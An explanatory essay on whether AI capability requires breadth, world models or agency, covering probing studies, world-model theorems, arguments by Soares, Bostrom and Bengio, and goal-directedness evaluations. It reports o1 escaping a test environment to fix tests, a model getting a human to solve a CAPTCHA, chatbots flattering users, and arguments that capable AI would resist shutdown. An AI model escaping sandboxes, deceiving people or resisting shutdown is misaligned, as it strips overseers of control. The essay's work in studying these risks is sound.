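MAI-DxO works through a simulated case much as a doctor would, by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists, so the study doesn't show that MAI-DxO is better than the best specialists, whom a hospital would probably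 consult about a very hard case.

It probably isn't narrow either, except in its use. An earlier Microsoft paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes software that directed a general language model to play a panel of doctors, with one proposing diagnoses, for example, and another challenging them. The software performed best with o3, a general model from OpenAI. If the 2026 version works the same way, MAI-DxO resembles the bus company's chatbot, and its success is no evidence that medical skill can exist without broader abilities.

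### Schneider's "savant systems"

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word "savant" for broad AI systems rather than narrow ones. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini "savant systems" because they combine abilities far beyond ours with serious deficits. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up answers, tell users what they want to hear and reproduce biases in their training data. Occasionally they behave erratically, as when a Microsoft chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage in 2023.

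Schneider uses the term to challenge the common forecast that AI will first match a normal human in every ability and only then surpass people. Chatbots already exceed people in some ways, so they would have to get worse at those things to match a normal human. Schneider thinks no developer would bother to do that. AI might therefore go from uneven to superintelligent without ever being humanlike, and people waiting for a humanlike stage could miss what is happening.

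Schneider contrasts savant systems with programs that excel only at chess, Go or recognising faces. For Schneider, a savant system must be able to combine information from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe savant systems more broadly, as having at least one ability above the human standard and some below it, which is also true of the chess program Stockfish. We can therefore learn little about savant systems in Schneider's sense from evidence about chess programs.

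The word "savant" suits chatbots better than chess programs in one way, because human savants also have broad abilities. Leslie Lemke played the piano, but he could also understand speech and respond to an audience.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider and go further, denying that we can rank all intelligent things on one scale, even roughly. The usual ordering, with narrow AI below people, artificial general intelligence (AGI) level with them and superintelligence above, depends on such a scale.

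To build such a scale, someone would have to list the kinds of mental task, decide how much each one matters and combine the scores. A system might get 3.56 on one formula and a very different result on another that is just as reasonable. Choosing a formula based on human abilities would favour what people are good at. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for example, proposes to measure progress against a list of important human cognitive abilities. This is a sensible way to measure how closely a system matches people, but it could miss abilities that people lack.

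Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses form unfamiliar patterns, and it sometimes combines superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but often doesn't in today's AI.

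A single absurd mistake or brilliant result therefore doesn't prove whether a system has general ability, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. This seems right, and it makes breadth harder to measure, because testers can't try a few tasks and assume similar results on the rest.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also drop the division into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, since every intelligence is narrow in some ways. But they accept that chess programs and driverless cars are much narrower than people on almost any measure, and "narrow" can still be useful without a single scale. A competent chess player can do what Stockfish does, though less well, and can also cook, argue and catch a train, so the person is broader than Stockfish however we weigh the tasks. Waymo's cars and ChatGPT-3.5 are harder to compare because each can do things the other can't. Kasirzadeh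 and Gabriel judge the chatbot broader, but that depends on counting driving as one field and translation and advice as more than one.

Their definition of intelligence could also mislead because it includes goals. AlphaFold uses information to achieve a biologist's goal, so meeting the definition doesn't imply that a system has goals of its own.

### Superhuman skill in general models

For years the best examples of superhuman AI were narrow. By December 2026, major mathematical results were coming from general models working as agents.

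On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work if they all ran throughout, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

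The skill that produced this proof is less of an island than Stockfish's, because models of this kind can also write software, translate and answer questions about law. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI. They still have gaps, but their general ability is far above a chess program's.

Narrow superhuman systems such as Stockfish and AlphaFold still show that extreme skill is possible without breadth, at least in a game with fixed rules or on a single well-defined question. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies a clear trend towards general systems, and the mathematical results fit that trend. Someone who expects future AI to be like Stockfish needs to explain why other fields will resemble chess more than they resemble mathematics.

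The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't establish that superhuman mathematics requires breadth. AI companies have invested heavily in general models, so these would produce many of the major results even if a specialised program could do as well. The companies also train these models intensively on mathematics, so a model's mathematical skill might depend little on its other abilities. But a research proof may draw on ideas from many areas, and working in a large team takes communication and planning, which a chess program doesn't need. Researchers could test how much breadth contributes by training a model of the same size on mathematics alone and giving it the same problems.

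## World models inside AI systems

Stockfish has a model of chess because programmers wrote the rules into it, so it can work out the position after any legal move. A neural network starts without rules. It is a large set of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the network's outputs are good. The trained network might contain a model of the field or a collection of shortcuts that happen to work. The same uncertainty arose with DG and RN, the two calendar savants, who answered ordinary questions equally well, although only DG could work out an unfamiliar year from a fragment. Researchers can examine a network's internal workings as well as its answers.

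### Reading and editing an Othello board

The best-known search for a learned world model used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The network saw only sequences such as "F5, D6, C3", never a board or the rules. Such a list doesn't directly show who owns a square, because a disc can change colour many times.

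Li's team used a method called probing to test whether the network kept track of the board. As a network reads a game, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The team trained a second, much smaller network, the probe, to identify the contents of each square from these numbers alone, and it succeeded. However, a powerful probe might work out the board for itself rather than read it from the activations. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it can only add up the activations with different weights, but Li's linear probes did poorly.

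Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Once the researchers used those labels, a linear probe could recover the board state. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that this worked even for a version of the network with a single layer.

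A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Researchers therefore edit the activations to test whether it does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one such edit, which pushes the activations for an empty square towards "mine". The network then predicts moves that would be legal if the player had a disc there. This is good evidence that it uses its representation of the board to choose moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the process as first updating the board and then working out the legal moves.

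A world model has to predict the effects of changes as well as represent the current state. Othello-GPT has at least part of a domain model, because it has to update its representation of the board correctly after each move, including the discs that turn over.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program with a neural network that suggests a move from a position in a single pass, before the program does any searching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the network looks ahead during that pass rather than relying on pattern recognition alone. In positions where Leela rated a single line of play as best, a simple probe of the network's activations could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large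 effect on the move the network chose.

The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the result shows that the network can look ahead, not that it usually does. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the behaviour varies greatly with the position. In some positions the network processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and it considers more than one line of play.

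A network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed there or been overridden. It concluded that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network has no model of the position.

### How superhuman Go programs lose

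KataGo is a superhuman program for the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against it. They won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. The weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

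KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so it correctly works out which position each move leads to. It more likely misjudged how good the positions were, which its network had to learn from experience. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it probably met few positions like these because a strong player has little reason to create them. Go programs may have improved since 2022, but the experiment shows that a system can model the rules perfectly and achieve superhuman results against ordinary opponents while still badly misjudging part of its field.

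### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

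A network with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. For solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers trained it further on a related task, predicting the force of gravity on each planet. They supplied some of the correct forces and checked its predictions for the rest, which were poor even for our own solar system. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of them cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When it searched the predictions of a simple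 method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the network could hardly have learned the planets' masses from their orbits, which makes the task harder than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data, after which only the distance still varied within that system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was again nonsense. Missing information about mass therefore probably doesn't explain the failure.

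The researchers also gave a small version of the test to three general language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt gave each model a planet's positions and ten correct values, but did not identify the values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

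Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. Nearly all the moves these networks predicted were legal. But when the researchers trained one of them to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves but had lost some of the other detail.

How much the blurring matters depends on the test. In one, the researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on 100 examples. A network with a firm grasp of the board should give the same answer whenever two lists of moves lead to the same position. Previous training on Othello made one type of network, the transformer, no better at this than an untrained one. But the same training helped considerably with questions about the board that have a natural answer:

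| Question about the board | Correct after training on Othello moves | Correct without that training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

These results are compatible with the earlier work on Othello-GPT, because a network can contain a usable representation of the board and still not rely on it when learning something new from a few examples. The orbit network is the stronger example of skill without the expected model, although it may have had a model closer to Kepler's, which is enough to predict orbits.

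### What a wide range of goals requires

Experiments like these cover one network at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about any agent, however it works inside. If an agent succeeds at enough varied goals with several steps, anyone who can question it about its choices can reconstruct a model of its environment. The theorem makes these assumptions:

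- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the current state and has at least two possible actions. The chance that an action leads to a particular next state depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time.
- The agent can take on different goals. A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest series.
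- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a failure rate, δ, of 0.

The world model here is a table of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

Suppose a delivery robot presses a button at a door, and the door opens 70% of the time. To learn this figure from the robot's choices alone, we give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It first beeps or flashes its light, which commits it to one of them, and then presses the button on ten visits to the door. It achieves the goal if it beeped and the door opens at most k times, or if it flashed its light and the door opens more than k times.

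| k | Chance of success after beeping | Chance of success after flashing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Beep |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

A perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping when k reaches 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. The estimate happens to be exact here, but the robot would switch at the same point for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses make the estimate more precise. A less capable robot, with a failure rate of 0.4, might not switch until k reaches 8. We could fill in the whole table by asking similar questions about every state and action.

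If p is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal of ten presses has depth 21, because each press counts as two steps and the beep or flash adds one more. If the robot is perfect, the error for the door is at most 0.14 at this depth and at most 0.05 at depth 201. The error is also at most 0.05 for a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, provided it can do so at depth 2,001. An agent therefore needs an accurate model for long goals, even if it usually fails at them.

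The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the limit at depth 21 would be about 0.03, so the robot could treat the door as permanently shut.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on simulated agents in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered model fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. However, the researchers had built these agents with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

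### How strong the theorem is

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call the goals in the proof unnatural and point out that success at them is equivalent to modelling the individual probabilities. In the door example, asking the robot to choose at every value of k is close to asking it how often the door opens. The theorem is therefore less surprising than its title suggests. It shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

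*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxed the assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose partly at random and to simpler goals with only two alternatives. The proof also covers agents that can't see the whole state, but such an agent can achieve the goals by moving at random after its first choice, and might not notice when it succeeds. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

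The requirement to do well on every goal is also unrealistic. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any fixed standard, an imperfect agent without memory will fall short on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore tests one probability at a time, and shows that good performance on goals about the door guarantees an accurate model of the door, even if the agent gets other things wrong. The procedure checks the result against the true probability, so testers must already know it.

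In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaced the requirement with good average performance over a set of test goals, which is closer to how people measure real systems. Nayebi also states the main limitation of all such results, which is that they don't show that an agent can distinguish between things its goals never test. The Othello networks fit this well. They tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves, which they never needed to tell apart to predict legal moves.

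### A system with only the next step or one goal

Richens and colleagues proved a separate result for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose the door has two buttons and the robot's goal is to open it immediately. The robot only has to identify the button that is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Even if the robot is perfect at every goal of this kind, its choices place no limit on what the probabilities could be.

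The result for immediate goals means that we can't infer a world model from such a system's success, but the system may still have one. Othello-GPT learned by predicting one move at a time, yet it developed an internal representation of the board. It couldn't see the board, so it had to reconstruct the position from the earlier moves to know which moves were legal. Language models similarly learn by predicting one piece of text at a time, and the result doesn't imply that they lack world models either.

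Harwood and colleagues studied agents whose single goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. They assumed that the agent acts perfectly, sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same state. They also assumed that, before watching the agent, we consider every possible environment equally likely. Learning its choices then gives us exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions.

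In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A complete model of that world has 1,900 independent probabilities, and 46 bits is enough to state about seven of them to two decimal places. This 46-bit figure is the same for every goal that prefers some states to others. A perfect agent with one goal could therefore work from a list of the best action in each state, with no record of what any action leads to.

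### Height of skill and breadth of goals

No computer could store such a list for chess, because there are far too many positions. A strong player needs something more compact. Programmers can supply it, as they did when they gave Stockfish the rules, or training can produce it, as it did with the look-ahead in Leela's network. Narrow skill in a large field therefore probably needs some kind of domain model, but because of this practical limit rather than the theorem.

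That model only has to be as good as the task requires. Systems have predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity, and legal moves without a complete representation of the board. KataGo's losses show that even a superhuman program can have large gaps. A program can win most of its games by handling the positions its usual opponents create, which may be a small part of the game.

The theorem guarantees a more accurate domain model as an agent becomes more skilled, meaning that it fails less often or achieves longer goals. But the model only has to cover the environment in which the agent pursues those goals. If the states are chess positions, even a perfect player that could achieve goals of any length would only have to model chess. It would need a model of weather, money or other people only if its goals involved them.

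A system with broader goals therefore needs a broader world model, but broad goals may not be the only way to get one. A network trained on text from every subject could develop a broad model even if its owners use it only to answer questions about bus timetables.

A goal can also be broader than its description suggests. "Win at chess" and "drive to the station" each name a single task, but nothing outside the board affects a chess game, while a driverless car may have to predict what a child chasing a ball will do or recognise that a row of cones means the road is closed. A system that drives well everywhere would need a much wider world model than Stockfish does, even if it could only drive.

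## Does greater capability bring agency?

To have agency is to pursue goals over many steps and in varied situations, and to revise plans when they fail. AlphaFold has practically none, and Stockfish has a little within a game. An assistant has more if it can book a holiday and switch to a train when the airline cancels the flight, because far more can go wrong with a trip than in a chess game.

Intelligence is not part of this definition. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats intelligence as one of three components of agency, alongside goal-directedness and the range of actions open to a system. Including it helps in judging how dangerous a system is, but makes every more intelligent system more of an agent by definition. Agency also doesn't depend on whose goal the system pursues. The travel assistant pursues its user's goal, while much of the worry about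 advanced AI is about systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

People who expect more capable AI to be more agentic may have any of three claims in mind:

- *The necessity claim*: no system can do hard enough tasks without pursuing goals.
- *The training claim*: training a system on long tasks makes it pursue goals, even if there is some other way to do the tasks.
- *The commercial claim*: developers will build agents because customers will pay more for them.

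Each claim could be true without the others. A system that did excellent research without pursuing any goal would refute the necessity claim, but companies might still prefer to sell agents. A law against autonomous AI could stop companies from selling agents without affecting whether the other two claims are true.

### Do hard tasks require goals?

The best-known argument for the necessity claim comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, was answering people who thought that language models had turned out to want very little. The argument has four steps:

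1. A long task in the real world, such as a large engineering project, runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that drifts towards a new target at each obstacle will not reach the target it started with.
3. A system that reliably succeeds must therefore keep returning to the same target, whatever gets in its way.
4. To return to a target in this way is to want it, in a purely behavioural sense.

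Soares uses "want" to describe behavior and makes no claim about feelings. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

Soares admits that the connection seems almost tautological, and for tasks of this kind it nearly is, because the same behaviour counts as both succeeding and wanting. But the argument then covers only capabilities of this kind. Designing a bridge on paper is a hard problem, although nothing unexpected happens between the question and the answer. The designer does have to abandon bad ideas and return to the specification, which is a little like pursuing a goal. Still, this is closer to what Stockfish does than to getting the bridge built, which can mean dealing with late steel deliveries and floods.

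Step 3 also doesn't establish which part of a system holds the target. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot for advice whenever something goes wrong, and the chatbot gives a good answer each time and then stops. Together, the builder and chatbot keep returning to the plan until the house is built, but the chatbot alone does not. If a short program takes the builder's place and keeps asking what to do next, the combination is an agent by Soares's standard. Its goal may still be a line of text that anyone can change. Soares's argument applies to the whole combination and doesn't establish whether the most capable part must have goals.

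Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, developed this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In Drexler's model, highly capable AI takes the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might propose designs for a bridge, another calculate loads, and another estimate costs. Developing new AI is also a set of tasks, so services can speed up AI research without a single agent that improves itself. People could build agents on top of the services, but they wouldn't need agents to get the benefits.

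This is a good answer to anyone who thinks advanced AI must be one unified agent, but a weaker answer to Soares, because someone or some program still has to coordinate the services when the river floods. If people do it, the project can go only as fast as they do, and if a program does it, that program has agency. Drexler doesn't dismiss the risk from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

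The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that a system that succeeds at varied goals must have a world model. It doesn't show that a capable system must have goals, so it doesn't support the necessity claim either.

### What follows from having a goal

Much of the fear of agentic AI rests on a further argument. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system with the goal of curing a disease or making paper clips will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its current goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. It might therefore resist being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

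The argument begins with a system that already has a final goal, so it can't show that capability produces goals. It also applies only if that goal concerns the wider world. Stockfish defends its king, but it does nothing to prevent its owner from closing the program, because its model of chess contains no owner or off switch. A driverless car models more of the world, but its goal is still only to finish the trip.

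Even a system with broad goals might not resist. A reviewer commenting beneath Soares's essay points out that an AI could want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, as many people do, and that integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict. This is possible in principle, but Bostrom's argument shows why the desire for integrity would have to be strong and reliable, since a capable system would often find that breaking a promise helped the project.

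### Goals that come from training

The training claim can hold even if goals aren't strictly necessary. Training changes a system in whatever way improves its score, so if pursuing a target is the easiest way to do well on long tasks, training will tend to produce systems that do so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument and says that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want docile tools.

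The page gives two examples from OpenAI. The company's o1 model escaped a test environment to fix broken tests, and another model thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Each model got round an obstacle in a way that nobody had suggested, but it was still working on the task it had been given, so the examples are much better evidence of persistence than of new goals.

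Soares thinks new goals are likely too. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting good food, warmth and friends, which used to go along with having descendants. Birth control then made it clear that wanting these things was separate from wanting descendants. Similarly, an AI trained to pursue one target may come to pursue something that merely went along with it during training. Soares says this part has even less argument behind it than the first. The comparison with evolution shows that such a mismatch can happen, but developers can at least try to test AI in new situations and correct it, which evolution could not do with people.

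Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts much of this diagnosis but draws a different conclusion. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unintended goals to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for answers that have a good effect on the person judging them. If training is the cause, different training might produce a capable system without goals.

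### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such a system. At its centre is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Two features of its training are meant to keep goals out:

- *Contextualisation.* The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". A message in which a person begs not to be switched off becomes a fact about that person, which the predictor has to explain and has no reason to imitate.
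- *Consequence invariance.* Training never favours a predictor because of what its answers bring about. A predictor that learned to say whatever made its forecasts come true would gain nothing by it.

The predictor can still forecast what agents will do, including what will happen if someone acts on its forecast. It can do this without wanting any of those outcomes, just as a seismologist can predict an earthquake without wanting one.

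Bengio and colleagues also place a guardrail around the predictor. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much harm the answer could do, and the system withholds it if the added risk is too high. Their main theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even so, because they underestimate the harm. It puts a limit on the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

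Suppose we group all the predictors that training could start from according to how well they fit the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

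The argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. R might be small because the theorem covers only harms that need many coordinated errors. If a disaster required 50 separate false reassurances, and a random predictor had a one in ten chance of giving each, the probability of it giving all 50 would be 10⁻⁵⁰, provided the errors were independent. But a predictor with a general tendency to underestimate harm would give all 50 for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the errors that matter follow patterns that are common among predictors with similar training scores.

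The case for a small C is that consequence invariance removes any direct reward for being dangerous. Training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they share a feature that it rewards. Bengio and colleagues propose testing for this by checking whether the information available to the training process can be used to distinguish dangerous predictors from others that fit the data equally well. That experiment would be worthwhile and seems more informative than refining the theorem further.

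The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, several predictors interacting or agents built on top of the predictor. It also doesn't show that a predictor trained this way would be as capable as current models. The argument for its accuracy assumes enough computing power, and the paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. The Scientist AI is a serious argument that high capability without goals is possible, but it isn't yet an example of it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

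Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments, search for information and use tools, all of which look like agency. They reply that ordinary code outside the predictor can do these things by following simple, explicit rules that people can inspect. This keeps goals out of the predictor, but it largely accepts Soares's point about the system as a whole, because the outside code still has to pursue the experiment.

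### Why developers build agents

The commercial claim would hold even if everyone agreed that tool AIs were possible and safer than agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen considers a proposal to limit AI to providing information, with people approving and carrying out every action. He argues, for two reasons, that such tools will lose to agents.

One argument that greater capability brings agency is economic. Having a person approve each step is slow and expensive, so a company can do more work for less money by letting the AI act without approval. This is persuasive for routine work where mistakes cost little, such as sorting invoices, but less so where a mistake could be ruinous or the law requires a person to be responsible.

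Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. He writes that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", meaning that each can be treated as learning which actions earn a reward. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think should learn faster than one that can't. The success of language models complicates this argument, since they acquired a lot of ability just by predicting a fixed body of text. Developers have since added a lot of training by reward, which fits Gwern's forecast better. But choosing how long to think about a sum is a very limited kind of action, and a system could learn to do it well without having any goal beyond getting the sum right.

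*Tools want to become agents* describes a more direct route from capability to agency. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. The AI itself is one of the most useful of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The person can refuse, but must then choose a plan that looks worse.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that people want and are building agents with goals, and suggested using a non-agentic predictor to monitor them in the short term. Be Giant also describes this as the Scientist AI's first use. If it works, the predictor would make agents safer to sell, so it might well increase their number.

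In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre treats agency in capable AI as a choice. He separates autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the greatest danger lies in systems that are high in all three. AlphaFold, driverless cars and chatbots that only answer questions each lack at least one of them. In his view, systems like these could provide most of the benefits of AI, and people should prevent companies from combining all three.

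The distinction is useful, and the examples show that today's systems can have some of the three without the others. They don't show that this will remain true at the highest levels of capability, which the necessity claim denies. The commercial claim doesn't refute Aguirre either, because it is only a prediction about what companies will do if nobody stops them.

### Measuring goal-directedness apart from ability

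A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

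For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Picking blocks at random would give an average height of 15 centimetres. If the model's skill at measuring blocks should let it average 17, but it averages only 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieves half the improvement over random choice that its skill allows. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

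The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks with toy blocks in a text-based world, and separately tested the skills that each task needs.

| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time | Estimating a block's height |
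| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough for it to make full use of its abilities.

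More capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling. This suggests goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, at least across tasks with blocks.

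These results are evidence against the idea that ability and goal-directedness are the same thing. They are weaker evidence on whether the two rise together, because only eight models were tested and the researchers left out "thinking" models, which often made up the replies they were supposed to wait for. All eight models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. In addition, a model that made little effort in the separate skill tests would seem less able than it is, which would make its effort on the full task look better than it was.

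A low score needn't mean that a model has few goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be doing so because of this training. The devaluation experiments on people had a similar problem, because someone who kept pressing for unwanted snacks might have had another reason to press.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model keeps to a goal when something tempting is nearby. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate mazes drawn in text. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but did equally well when they rotated or reflected a maze, so it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

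When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the key, again useless, in 67% of runs. So the model could pursue an intermediate goal when it needed to, but it also sometimes pursued one that served no purpose. The distraction was mild, since the model still almost always reached the exit in the maze without a door.

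Arghal and colleagues also used the network's activations to recover some of the model's planned moves and a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions broadly fitted this map, even when they were not the best moves in the real maze. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were.

### The "hot mess" study

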